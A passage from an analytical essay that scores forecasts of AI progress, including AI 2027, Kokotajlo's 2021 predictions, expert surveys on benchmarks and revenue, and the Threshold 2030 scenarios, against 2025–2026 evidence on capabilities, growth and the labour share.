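The authors deserve credit for making claims specific enough to fail and for publishing their calculations. But they graded their own forecasts, and they admit that some successes were easy because parts of the text described things already true in April 2025. They also didn't compare the story with a simple alternative, such as extending each 2024 trend in a straight line. A forecast at 65% of the right pace is much more impressive if the straight line would have managed 30% than if it would have managed 90%.

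The pace also can't show whether the writers' probabilities were good. The invented forecaster who thought 2027 the most likely year gave it only a 20% chance. If advanced AI arrives in 2029, a story set in 2027 will have been two years early, but her probabilities may still have been good.

If progress continues at 65% of the story's pace, the transition from fully automated coding to superintelligence, which *AI 2027* places within 2027, will run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group expects computing power and research staff to grow more slowly, so it puts the transition between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The story's figures for 2026 will be a harder test than those for 2025. They include a leading company with $55 billion in annual revenue and a $2.5 trillion valuation, and AI that makes research on AI software 1.9 times faster by the end of the year.

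### Other forecasts of AI progress

People took *AI 2027* seriously partly because of Kokotajlo's 2021 blog post, "What 2026 Looks Like". Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by a blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, says that Kokotajlo "got it all right", but it also lists exceptions. Two events happened earlier than he expected. America restricted chip exports to China in late 2022 instead of mid-2024, and AI first beat people at Diplomacy, a board game about negotiation, in late 2022 instead of 2025. The effect on society was also smaller than he expected, because a wave of AI-generated propaganda never really came.

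This is good evidence that a detailed story can be a useful forecast, but it comes from one post that became famous because it did well. If 100 people had written such stories in 2021, and each had a 5% chance of doing equally well by luck, about five would have succeeded. *2025 in AI predictions* helps correct for this because it also includes people who were wrong. For example, one programmer wrongly predicted that his own company would build artificial general intelligence by the end of 2025, and offered to bet up to $100,000 on it.

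Larger groups have erred in both directions. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress. But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that forecasters had overestimated progress in 2025. Respondents to the survey it discusses had predicted a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of that year, according to AI Futures Project, and the best result was 81%. Both findings can be true, because the two groups contain different people, who answered questions about different tests over different periods.

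The same respondents underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two. In 2025, AI's software skills improved more slowly than they forecast, and customers spent more. Economists usually expect AI to improve quickly and businesses to be slow to pay for it. One year and one benchmark are too little evidence to reject that view, but they are a reason not to assume that every delay will come from adoption.

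Even accurate benchmark forecasts may not help much in predicting the economy. Epoch AI notes that forecasters who expected human-level AI before 2030 also predicted faster gains on benchmarks. But someone who thinks the tests measure the wrong things can predict high scores and still expect human-level AI to take much longer. If scores rise as predicted, that won't settle her disagreement with someone who expects human-level AI soon.

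### Threshold 2030, two years on

The forecasts made in Boston in October 2024 are about 2030, so none of the main economic ones can be scored yet. The conference's capability scenarios can already be compared with current AI.

Scenario 1, in which the AI of 2030 is a stronger version of the AI of 2024 with much the same limits, already looks like an underestimate for software. AI Futures Project judged that by the end of 2025 coding agents were making substantial changes to programs with increasing autonomy. In the usage data in the model by Korinek and colleagues, AI also often does tasks alone. But an agent that works alone on an assigned task is still responding to instructions, so one could argue that Scenario 1 partly matches.

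In programming, the closer match is Scenario 2, in which AI systems excel at well-defined tasks but still need supervision. Nobody can say how close, because AI is supposed to win 95% of a set of tasks that the published description doesn't list. More than three years remain, enough time for Scenario 3 to arrive or for progress to stall.

The American economy has changed much less, with growth still near 2.4% a year and labour force participation near 62%. The exception is the labour share, which Axios reported at a record low of 53%. The Boston attendees had forecast a stable share, but their forecast was for the whole world in 2030.

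AI can't directly account for much of that fall. By Korinek and colleagues' estimate, people used it for only 1.4% of the economy's work in mid-2026. Even if AI had taken over all of that work and every dollar of the wages had gone to owners of capital, a labour share of 60% would have dropped by only

0.6 × 1.4 = 0.84 points

The same estimate explains why growth looks normal. With a gain per use of 0.30 to 0.45, the productivity rule puts AI's total contribution so far at 0.25% to 0.4%, which is too small to distinguish from ordinary revisions to GDP. Revenue is a misleading guide to AI's effect on growth, because OpenAI's $20 billion at the end of 2025 was extraordinary for a young company but less than 0.1% of American GDP.

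So near-normal growth in 2026 is only weak evidence for the cautious forecasts. Both a sceptic who thinks AI will never matter much to the economy and someone who thinks the effects will arrive in 2029 expected it. Suppose the sceptic had put the chance of near-normal growth this year at 95% and the other person had put it at 90%. An observer who had thought their two views equally likely should now give the sceptic's view a 51% chance of being right.

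The two views differ more in what they predict next. If the cautious forecasters are right about the economy, firms will keep buying AI but use it for a limited range of tasks, each use will save about as much as it does today, and growth will stay between 2% and 3% for the rest of the decade. If the economy is only lagging, people will use AI for much more of their work before GDP shows it, and savings per use will rise as firms reorganise. Jobs in the most exposed occupations, such as programming, should also change well before total employment does.

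The scenarios published by Korinek and colleagues allow a rough timetable. If the share of work for which people use AI grows by a steady percentage each year from 1.4% in mid-2026 to the figure assumed for 2030, it passes these points:

| Scenario | End of 2027 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | 2.2% | 4% |
| Substantial | 3.5% | 12% |
| Extreme | 5.2% | 30% |

A share near 2% at the end of 2027 would favour the cautious view, and a share near 5% would favour the lag. The share may not rise steadily, since new technologies often spread slowly at first. The 1.4% figure is partly a judgement, so a change in how researchers measure the share could easily look like a change in the economy.

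People who believe in a lag also need to commit to a date, because without one they can explain away any number of years of ordinary growth. A prediction that growth will exceed 4% by 2029 can be proved wrong. So can a cautious forecaster's prediction that it will stay below 3%, provided she doesn't later attribute a boom to something other than AI.
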